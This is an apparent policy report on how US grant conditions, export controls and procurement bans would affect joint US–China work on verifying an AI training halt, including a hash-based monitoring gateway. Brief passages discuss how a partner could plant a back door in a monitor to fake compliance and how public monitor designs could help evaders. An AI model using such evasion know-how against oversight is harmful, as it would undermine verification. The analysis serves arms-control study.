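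A foreign talent recruitment programme counts as malign only if it meets two conditions. First, the scientist receives something of value, such as a salary, research money, free travel or an honorary title, in exchange for at least one of nine things. These include transferring American intellectual property without permission, recruiting others, hiding the arrangement from an employer or funder, and signing a contract that the scientist cannot normally end. Second, the sponsor is a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an entity based in one, or an institution or programme on the Section 1286 lists. Chinese funding alone therefore does not make an ordinary visiting professorship in Beijing malign.

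The best-known prosecution shows the kind of conduct that concerned Congress. Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, held American defence and health grants while he had a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about the contract. He was not charged with spying or stealing technology.

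The act also protects some scientific contact. Agencies' policies on talent programmes may not bar scientists from publishing research that is not legally controlled, attending international conferences or joining projects built on an open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information. This protection does not apply if an institution on the Section 1286 list funds, organises or manages the activity.

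Under a halt agreement, researchers' eligibility for federal grants would depend more on the terms of their employment than on the topic of their work. If China paid an American engineer to help test monitoring devices there, the engineer could keep the technical data confidential and remain eligible. The engineer would not remain eligible if the contract required hiding the job from an American employer or funder.

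### What the Pentagon added by policy

On 7 January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memorandum that went well beyond section 215. Its decision matrix bars university research in collaboration with an entity on any of thirteen government lists. The 2025 matrix used four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The additions include Treasury sanctions lists, a list of telecommunications equipment that the government considers a security risk, and a list of companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. The new policy also bars research that uses equipment from a listed entity.

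The matrix separates these steps by legal source. Statute prohibits funding for joint fundamental research with an institution on the Section 1286 list and for anyone in a malign talent programme. The other twelve lists and the equipment ban come from the memorandum, so the department can change them without Congress. The introduction to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* presents the equipment ban and the funding limit as a single prohibition, although only the funding limit is statutory.

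Under the matrix, weaker ties lead to a closer review. Reviewers check the past five years for foreign funding, patents filed abroad first, posts at listed institutions and co-authors who work at those institutions. If they find any, they must arrange mitigation, which the department decides case by case. Co-authorship alone "should not be a basis for rejection".

The Pentagon's current list, published on 23 July 2026, includes 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, MeriTalk reported. Earlier versions focused on military academies and universities with strong defence ties, but this one added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's leading comprehensive universities. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called this "a watershed moment in US science policy" in the state-owned China Daily's *Pentagon list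 threatens US science edge* (2026). China's commerce ministry accused the US of turning scientific cooperation into a weapon.

The list includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), but not the university as a whole. Peking University and Zhejiang University are not on it.

### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and with organisations it considers rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres. It told the universities to report by 31 August and to end problematic partnerships if they wanted to remain eligible for federal research money.

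The Pentagon did not name the universities, but an American official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said that most of the council's members had moved away from listed partners after the first list, and feared that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list. Some universities also had little time to respond, since the Pentagon had added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the list less than four weeks before the order.

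The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), an account of the department's release, reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Moolenaar* (2026), which the House Select Committee on the CCP released the same day, describes these as more than 80 terminated collaborations with Chinese entities. But the Pentagon does not equate each action with one research project, and some of the actions were precautionary and involved entities not on the Section 1286 list.

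The audits therefore reached further than Section 215, which limits what a Pentagon award may pay for. The order covered partnerships that the Pentagon was not necessarily funding. The department also praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for acting quickly and going beyond "minimum compliance". University lawyers will probably conclude that cutting a lawful tie is safer than defending it.

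### The science foundation's planned ban

On 8 July 2026, the NSF announced its own ban. It had previously assessed the risks of foreign partnerships case by case and asked researchers to reduce them. Its letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, concluded that reducing the risks was no longer sufficient when a partner was on a government list. The agency plans to use 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*.

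The letter bars NSF money from paying for research in collaboration with a listed entity or its employees. It also bars senior researchers on an NSF project from holding a position at a listed entity or taking research support from one during the award, even for unrelated work. Researchers and their universities would have to certify compliance when they apply. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* warns that a knowingly or recklessly false certification could expose a university to penalties under the False Claims Act. It also notes that the letter does not define research collaboration, so the term could cover joint papers, visiting scholars or shared data.

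No statute requires this ban, so a later NSF director could drop it. The lists come from different laws with different purposes, and most of those laws do not forbid joint research, as the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reminds its staff. *NSF Ban on China-Related Entities Seriously Damages China–US Scientific Cooperation* (Hu, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, criticizes the ban on the same grounds. The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, controls exports and does not prevent scientists from publishing a paper together. Hu is right about the lists, but an agency can use a list made for another purpose to set terms for its own grants.

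The ban was still a proposal in early December 2026. The NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the grant rules that will contain it, and issued a revised draft on 28 October. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, welcomed changes that tie the ban to specific lists and protect open international conferences and exchanges. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, McKenzie (2026) calls the latest version "watered-down" but reports that research organisations still warn the proposal could discourage useful partnerships. The ban may have some effect before the text is final, since the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page tells researchers that the NSF has already begun to incorporate the restrictions.

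Early reports that described the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions overstated its reach among top universities. The Chinese medical website DXY checked the public lists in mid-July and found no university-wide entry for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang (*Many Chinese Universities Blocked*, 2026). The Pentagon added two of the five nine days later. Because the NSF would rely on other agencies' lists, the Pentagon could widen the NSF's ban without a new NSF decision.

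The White House budget office has proposed a government-wide rule that would make listing almost irrelevant. It would bar federal grant money from any collaboration with a foreign adversary, including through a multinational project (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). Adding a Swiss partner, which can make a NASA project lawful, would not help. A statute or a political appointee could authorise an exception, so an administration that wanted joint verification research could approve it quickly. The office had meant the rule to take effect on 1 October, but the Senate passed a stopgap spending bill that blocked it until 11 December, according to China Daily.

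The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has separately tightened its terms. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access databases. According to DXY, citing a report in *Science*, the NIH told some grant holders in 2026 that they needed prior approval for papers with authors at foreign institutions, even if all the work took place in the United States.

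### The security case

Supporters of the rules argue that the government should not pay for research that helps the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, said after the audits that "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's military ambitions". In September 2025 his committee had reported about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half of the papers involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The count relies on acknowledgements, so it has the same weakness as the committee's later search for NASA papers. Still, it is hard to defend Pentagon-funded work with a Chinese military university as ordinary academic collaboration.

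The argument for a ban over case-by-case review is partly that a programme manager who knows physics well may know little about a Chinese laboratory's military clients, and the researcher has an incentive to describe the partner as harmless. A list lets people with access to intelligence judge the partner instead. Moolenaar also wants all agencies to use the same standard, so that a researcher whom the Pentagon turns down cannot take the same partnership to another funder.

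A list works less well where an institution does many things. Fudan has hospitals and humanities departments as well as engineers, and the funding limit covers fundamental research with any of them. The Pentagon itself calls international collaboration "an important mechanism for participating in the global scientific commons" in its matrix. Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute told China Daily that Washington had not made clear whether it wanted to stop specific military uses, slow Chinese science or reduce contact. A narrow list of laboratories would be enough to stop specific military uses, but reducing contact would require something like the budget office's proposal.

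### What happened to research

Existing studies mostly measure the effects of investigations that began in 2018, before Congress limited Pentagon funding. That year the NIH started asking universities about scientists who might have hidden grants or posts abroad, mostly in China. By early 2023 the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, according to *Science*.

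In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang examined the publication records of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the investigations with those whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. After 2018, the scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to the others, and the gap was clearer when the researchers weighted papers by impact. The decline was larger in fields where scientists had received more NIH money and worked more with China.

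This design controls for anything that affected all international collaborators equally, and the pattern across fields is consistent with the investigations having had an effect. It cannot fully separate that effect from the pandemic's, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries and the data end in 2021. Lower output also does not show that the investigations failed, since an agency worried about leaks might consider a drop in papers acceptable.

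In a 2024 working paper, Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two colleagues studied scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, whether or not they had partners in China. They estimated that rising tensions reduced these scientists' productivity by 2 to 6 per cent. They also found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Glennon later told R&D World that her biggest concern was the supply of talent to American firms.

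The Justice Department's China Initiative probably frightened researchers more than any grant condition. It began in November 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage, and many of its cases concerned academics and undisclosed ties to China, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Several of these cases collapsed, including the one against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, which prosecutors dropped in January 2022. The Biden administration ended the programme the following month.

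Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 (*PNAS*, 2023). They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned against the China Initiative, distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measured intentions, and many people who think about leaving stay. Even so, many past grant holders apparently saw federal money as a personal legal risk.

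Evidence on AI is thinner, and it concerns the value of collaboration more than the harm done by the rules. A study in *Scientific Reports* by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues (2024) analysed about five million AI papers and matched joint US–Chinese papers with similar ones from each country alone. The joint papers had more impact. However, strong scientists may be more likely to find partners abroad, and matching can only partly correct for that.

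The number of joint US–Chinese papers in all fields fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while China kept rising in measures of research quality, according to a November 2025 Quincy Institute report cited in Hu's commentary. The fall has several possible causes, including the pandemic and China's own restrictions. China's continued rise suggests that less cooperation with Americans has not held Chinese science back much.

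Nobody has yet measured the effect of the 2025 funding limit, the January memorandum or the audits. Papers take too long to write and publish for the audits' effect to appear in publication data yet. The earlier studies suggest that researchers will avoid more than the rules prohibit.

### A joint project with Tsinghua

Suppose computer scientists at an American university and Tsinghua want to develop a way to check how much computing power an AI training run has used. Even if they plan to publish everything, export controls may still apply to some of the hardware and know-how. Whether the grant rules allow the project depends on who funds the American researchers and which part of Tsinghua is involved.

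| Who pays the American side | Partner: Tsinghua's computer science department (not listed) | Partner: Tsinghua's CISS (listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Possible after a security review | Not possible without a waiver |
| NSF, under its earlier practice | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| NSF, under the planned ban | Possible, with certification | Not possible |
| NASA | Not possible without certification to Congress, unless a third country joins | The same |
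| Any agency, under the budget office's proposal | Not possible without an exception | The same |
| Private foundation | No federal grant condition on the project | No condition on the project, but possible trouble for the researchers' other grants |

The listing of CISS could hinder joint work on verifying a halt. The centre has held a long-running dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so it has some of the Chinese experts whom an American verification team would most want to consult. If a Tsinghua computer scientist also works for CISS, Pentagon reviewers could treat that person as an employee of a listed entity and reject the joint project.

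The Pentagon's equipment rule could hinder research even with an approved partner. A method for checking Chinese training runs has to work on Chinese chips, and Huawei, which makes the most important ones, is on several of the thirteen lists. Taken literally, the January memorandum bars a university from using a Huawei server in Pentagon-funded research, even if no Chinese scientist takes part. The NSF's letter has no such ban, although Steptoe warns that the letter's reference to contracts might cover buying standard research tools from listed companies.

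The answer can also change while the scientists are writing their proposal, because Section 215 applies to the most recent version of the list. Moolenaar asked the Pentagon in October 2026 to add more institutions. If the Pentagon added all of Tsinghua University, the computer science department would move into the table's right-hand column. The Pentagon could still waive the limit, but its waiver would not bind the NSF.

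If Tsinghua paid for the American team's work, the project would avoid the conditions on a federal award. But the Pentagon requires mitigation if a researcher has taken money from a Chinese state entity in the past five years, so the team members might find their next defence grant harder to get.

Private American money is the simplest way to fund the project. A foundation could pay for it without a waiver, and the two teams could publish their method for both governments to use. The university would still have to agree, and the Pentagon has just praised seven universities for ending partnerships faster and more widely than it required.

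## Export controls on AI hardware and technical information

A privately funded team is not bound by the conditions on federal grants, but it must still obey export law. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sets out broad powers and goals but leaves the details to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS decides which items, recipients and uses need a licence, and publishes the rules as the Export Administration Regulations. Most of the export restrictions that would obstruct verification are therefore in rules that BIS can rewrite, and the changes sometimes take effect the day they are published.

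### How the law covers knowledge

Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, "export" includes both sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States (a "deemed export"). Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether in a drawing or an engineer's spoken explanation. Foreign persons include foreign governments, international organisations and most visitors. If American engineers gave controlled chip designs to the Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft treaty, that would count as a transfer to a foreign person, even though the United States would help run the body.

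According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing. A Chinese inspector who counts sealed servers or reads a power meter probably learns nothing that would help anyone build or run a chip, but one who watches engineers trace a fault in the links between chips might learn something that would. The company would have to plan the visit around what the inspector could learn.

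BIS's AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not require licences for deemed exports, so Chinese engineers at American chip firms could keep working on the controlled products. This exemption would be less useful to an inspector who had to report to Beijing, because sending inspection notes to China would be an ordinary export, which the exemption does not cover.

The same is true of joint projects. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section requires controls regardless of the form of the transaction, and specifically mentions joint development agreements.

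Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS gives sensitive items a code on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and the technology for making them all have codes and generally need a licence for export to China. Items subject to the regulations but without a code are classed as EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

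### Restricted recipients and restricted help

A supplier needs a licence to send most organisations on the Entity List anything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 software, and BIS often presumes it will refuse. Commerce has added Chinese AI developers including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019, Zhipu AI in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. It added Huawei, which makes AI chips and develops models, in May 2019. BIS revises the list several times a year, so a supplier has to check it before each transfer.

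The supplier may also have to check who owns the recipient. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. As part of a trade truce with China, it then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS extended the suspension, a supplier now needs the same licence for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed developer as for the developer itself.

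Export law also restricts how Americans may use their skills. The President must control US persons' activities relating to certain weapons and to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". Congress added the word "security" in 2022. A related provision of the U.S. Code requires licences for some kinds of support even if the items involved are uncontrolled. China might well assign inspections to its security services. An American engineer who trained those officials to use a monitoring tool could then need a licence, even if anyone could download the tool. The provision exempts activities authorised by a statute or regulation that another department administers, so Congress could protect such engineers in the legislation implementing an agreement.

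US rules also restrict Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS narrowed and clarified these limits in October 2023 to avoid unintended effects, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The limits could matter if a halt agreement relied on security features built into chips, because an American who helped a Chinese factory add those features might be supporting its production.

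The State Department's arms-export rules would rarely cover ordinary cameras, power meters or network equipment. They do cover technical data about weapons, which an inspector might see at a military data centre, and the department's policy is to refuse licences to export such data to China. Under the Arms Export Control Act (as reproduced by the data research group TRAC), officials must consider whether an export would harm arms control agreements, but they need not approve an export that would help one.

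Sanctions that Congress passed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 also suspend export licences for crime control and detection equipment, which includes polygraphs. The President would therefore have to lift the suspension on national interest grounds before American polygraphs could be used to interview AI engineers in China.

### Chips and computing power rented abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license exports of hardware that its rules restrict. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case licences for exports of some AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places. The total computing power exported may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States,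 according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

These conditions resemble parts of a verification system, since a third party confirms what the chips can do and the US government learns who will rent them. But only the US government receives this information, and China gets no comparable information about American data centres.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not import. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Guidance from May 2026, described by Greenberg Traurig, confirmed that BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own facilities anywhere in the world. However, another company could own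 the chips and rent them out.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also applies if the owner starts renting to such companies after the chips arrive and then transfers the chips or changes their use. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on remote computing but does not abandon it.

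The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. The measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

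At the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to exceed that ceiling without triggering the new US rule. The rule was meant to limit China's access to large amounts of computing power, so it is a poor substitute for a limit on everyone's training.

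Export controls could still help to enforce a halt, because they now give suppliers and data centre owners a reason to find out who uses large clusters in third countries. Inspectors working only in the United States and China would not see those clusters.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury Secretary has also done most of the public negotiating with China over AI. A change in policy towards verification might therefore lead to changes in the export rules fairly quickly.

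### Whether model weights are controlled

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, introduced the first control on weights. It covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but only in a press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether that press release legally counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The original regulation was still formally in force, so companies had to decide for themselves how far to follow it.

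The November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights (4E091), so BIS now has no control aimed specifically at weights. An American developer's private weights are probably still subject to export regulations as technology or software, so restrictions on listed companies, military users and weapons work can still apply.

BIS could also bring back a licence requirement quickly. It can notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

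### Information that needs no licence

Published information is outside the regulations, so an American may give it to anyone in China, including a company on the Entity List. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm this, except for encryption software, which has its own conditions. Information is published when it is made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example by posting it online. According to the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors who intend to publish may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers and organisers of open conferences. American and Chinese scientists can therefore exchange drafts of a joint paper on measuring computing power before it is published.

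The fundamental research exclusion covers technology and software that arise during a project, even before anyone writes a paper. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires the work to be science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for confidential information it supplied, and a federal laboratory may still put its own scientists' work through its normal review. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members.

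But technology supplied for the research stays controlled. If a chip company lent confidential designs to a joint American and Chinese team, the team's plan to publish its results would not exempt the designs from the controls. The exclusion also would not apply if the halt agreement let either government veto publication for security reasons, at least until the veto had expired or both governments had cleared the work.

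There may be good reasons for such a veto. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide people who want to evade it. A full description of a monitor would let Chinese engineers check that it contains no hidden functions, but it would also help a company look for ways around it. The simplest way to keep a monitor outside export law is therefore not always the safest.

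BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* describes a separate exclusion for developing and using technical standards, including procedures for checking that a product meets one. The standard must be public, or the participants must intend to make it public. The technology or software they release must also be classified as EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or fall into one of a few other categories, such as certain cryptographic functions.

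American companies had worried that an unpublished technical discussion could break the law if a company on the Entity List took part, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*. BIS acknowledged that its changes since 2019 had affected American participation in standards work. It issued a new version of the exclusion for standards work in July 2024 and amended it that October. Huawei's engineers could now help to write a public format for reporting AI incidents or for logging a data centre's traffic. American engineers still could not explain the design of an advanced AI chip at the same meeting, because separate controls cover chip designs.

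### Three items for a Chinese counterpart

Suppose an American AI company wants to show a Chinese institute how it measures the computing power used in training. It offers a test method it has already published, the unpublished source code of its monitoring tool, and the weights of an unreleased model on which the institute could try the method.

The published method needs no licence, regardless of which institute receives it. The main uncertainty is what the company's engineers add when they explain it. If they describe unpublished details of a chip to help the institute use the method, they release new technology. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would be allowed under the export rules if both sides shared only published material.

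If the source code is a general program that adds up power readings, it is probably EAR99, and an ordinary civilian institute could receive it without a licence. If the code contains controlled encryption functions or reveals how a controlled chip works, it may have its own export control classification number and need a licence. The company would also need a licence if the institute were on the Entity List, and perhaps if the institute belonged to a military or security service.

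BIS would decide on the application after giving other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy, a chance to review it. The company can ask BIS beforehand to classify the code or give an advisory opinion. It could also publish the code, which would normally free it from the controls unless the encryption rules applied. Guessing would be unwise, since a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

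The weights no longer need a licence just because they are weights, so sending them to an unlisted civilian institute may well be lawful without one. BIS would have to approve the transfer if the institute were listed, or if the company knew that the institute would use the model for weapons or military intelligence. If the developer had built the model for a weapons system, the State Department might have to decide on the transfer instead. Lawyers could disagree over whether weights are technology or software, and whether a model with particular abilities comes under another entry on the control list.

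American law therefore currently controls the designs of AI chips more tightly than the models that companies train on those chips. A model's weights are probably the most valuable of the three items, and a company would normally refuse to hand them over. A halt agreement should not require a company to share them, because the verifier needs evidence of how much computing power the training used, and the weights alone do not provide it.

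### How much verification would give away

The case against joint verification is that it is hard to check a system without learning about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of joint safety research. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Inspectors counting chips could also learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the site's security systems. A partner in designing a monitor could hide a back door in it and later use the back door to fake compliance.

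Bucknall and colleagues still conclude that rivals can cooperate more safely on verification and shared protocols than on research infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, and a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to improve the next model. Protocols such as common incident definitions record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because techniques for finding the most a model can do can also improve its performance. Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use the computers for other work.

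This ranking is a judgement about types of research, and Bucknall and colleagues do not test it against a record of actual leaks. One precedent they give is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Another is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance roughly how much the other could see.

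American and Chinese experts also agree on much of what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Verification hardware may fall within those sensitive areas, so this consensus does not settle how much engineers could safely share.

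How much a verifier learns depends on the method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues admit that careless verification could compromise sensitive information. For instance, to trust features inside a chip, the verifier may need to compare a scan of the finished chip with its design. American engineers could not normally give a Chinese inspector the design of an advanced AI chip without a licence.

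Power meters and interviews need much less technical exchange and are easier to start with. However, inspectors must analyse a meter's readings to work out what a computer was doing, and interviews work only if people tell the truth or inspectors can detect their lies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that such low-tech methods will be critical if countries need verification soon. It also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, which would reduce what inspectors learn by accident.

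Some newer designs try to collect strong evidence without revealing secrets to the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway rewrites parts of each message's address information where someone could hide a signal, then computes a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the originals.

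Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which reruns the work and tells the verifier whether it matches what the operator declared, without revealing the data. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

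Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see every hash that goes to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is sent. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers for the gateway, so neither can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

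If the gateway works as designed, running it would give a Chinese verifier almost no controlled technology. Engineers in both countries can study the design without a licence because it is public. But the gateway does not reveal secret work that stays inside the data centre, and it cannot detect undeclared data centres. It also depends on people watching the building for hidden cables and transmitters. The two governments would still have to agree on who ran the secure facility, where an American company's prompts, outputs and perhaps weights would have to be readable. Sending this data to a facility abroad could itself be an export.

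## Procurement bans and jointly trusted monitoring equipment

If a federal agency or one of its suppliers bought the gateways that Cankaya and colleagues propose, or the cameras and power meters in MIRI's draft treaty, procurement law would limit whose equipment it could choose. Some of these limits also cover equipment that suppliers use in their own buildings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing services to federal agencies, so a ban on what suppliers use could affect many of the data centres that inspectors would most want to monitor. The limits do not stop American and Chinese engineers from meeting or designing a device together.

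### Huawei, Chinese cameras and section 889

Section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only for purposes such as guarding government facilities, monitoring critical infrastructure and "other national security purposes". The Secretary of Defense can add equipment from any company that the Secretary reasonably believes has ties to the Chinese government.

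Since 13 August 2019, agencies may not buy a product or service that relies on this equipment as a substantial or essential component. Since 13 August 2020, they also may not sign or renew a contract with a company that uses such a product or service. The government's standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), applies the 2020 rule even to parts of the company that do no federal work. Universities and other grant recipients may not spend federal grant money on the equipment.

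The section exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route users' data or make it visible, but it has no exception for research or testing. According to a commentary on JD Supra, an agency head could at first grant a waiver to a supplier that disclosed all the covered equipment in its supply chain and planned to remove it. Those waivers could last no more than two years after each ban took effect, so the last ended in August 2022. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant a waiver in the interests of national security.

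The rule may soon cover more design work. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for the whole government, proposed that equipment count as "produced" by a company that designed or developed it or licensed the intellectual property in it. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) describes this as a clarification. The proposal could determine whether the rule covers a jointly designed monitor, because a network device that Huawei helped to design might count as Huawei equipment even if an American factory built it.

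### Chinese chips from December 2027

Section 5949 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 applies to chips inside products and names three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors, and CXMT and YMTC, which make memory. SMIC manufactures AI chips for Huawei, so the section also covers those chips. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government by publishing a decision.

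From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include these chips. The statute (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *41 U.S.C. § 4713*) is stricter for critical systems, mostly military and intelligence ones. For those, agencies also may not buy a product that contains no covered chip itself but uses another product that contains one. The FAR Council (2026) gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing a covered chip.

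Suppliers have more freedom under section 5949 than under section 889, because they may use covered chips in their own operations. According to a commentary on JD Supra, Congress may have left out a ban on such use because of chip industry lobbying, and regulators might add one. The FAR Council's proposed rule of February 2026 does not include such a ban, but it covers commercial computing services and defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products. A company bidding for a federal cloud contract would have to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that it was not offering the government any covered chips. If it found one later, it would have 72 hours to report it.

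Agencies can keep chips that are already in their systems when the ban begins. An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. The Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence can each grant a waiver that serves those interests, which the proposed rule defines to include foreign relations. The official who grants the waiver must notify Congress within 30 days.

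### The list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The list had 188 companies after the Pentagon added the technology group Alibaba on 8 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The section does not ban purchases, but Congress has since attached consequences to being listed.

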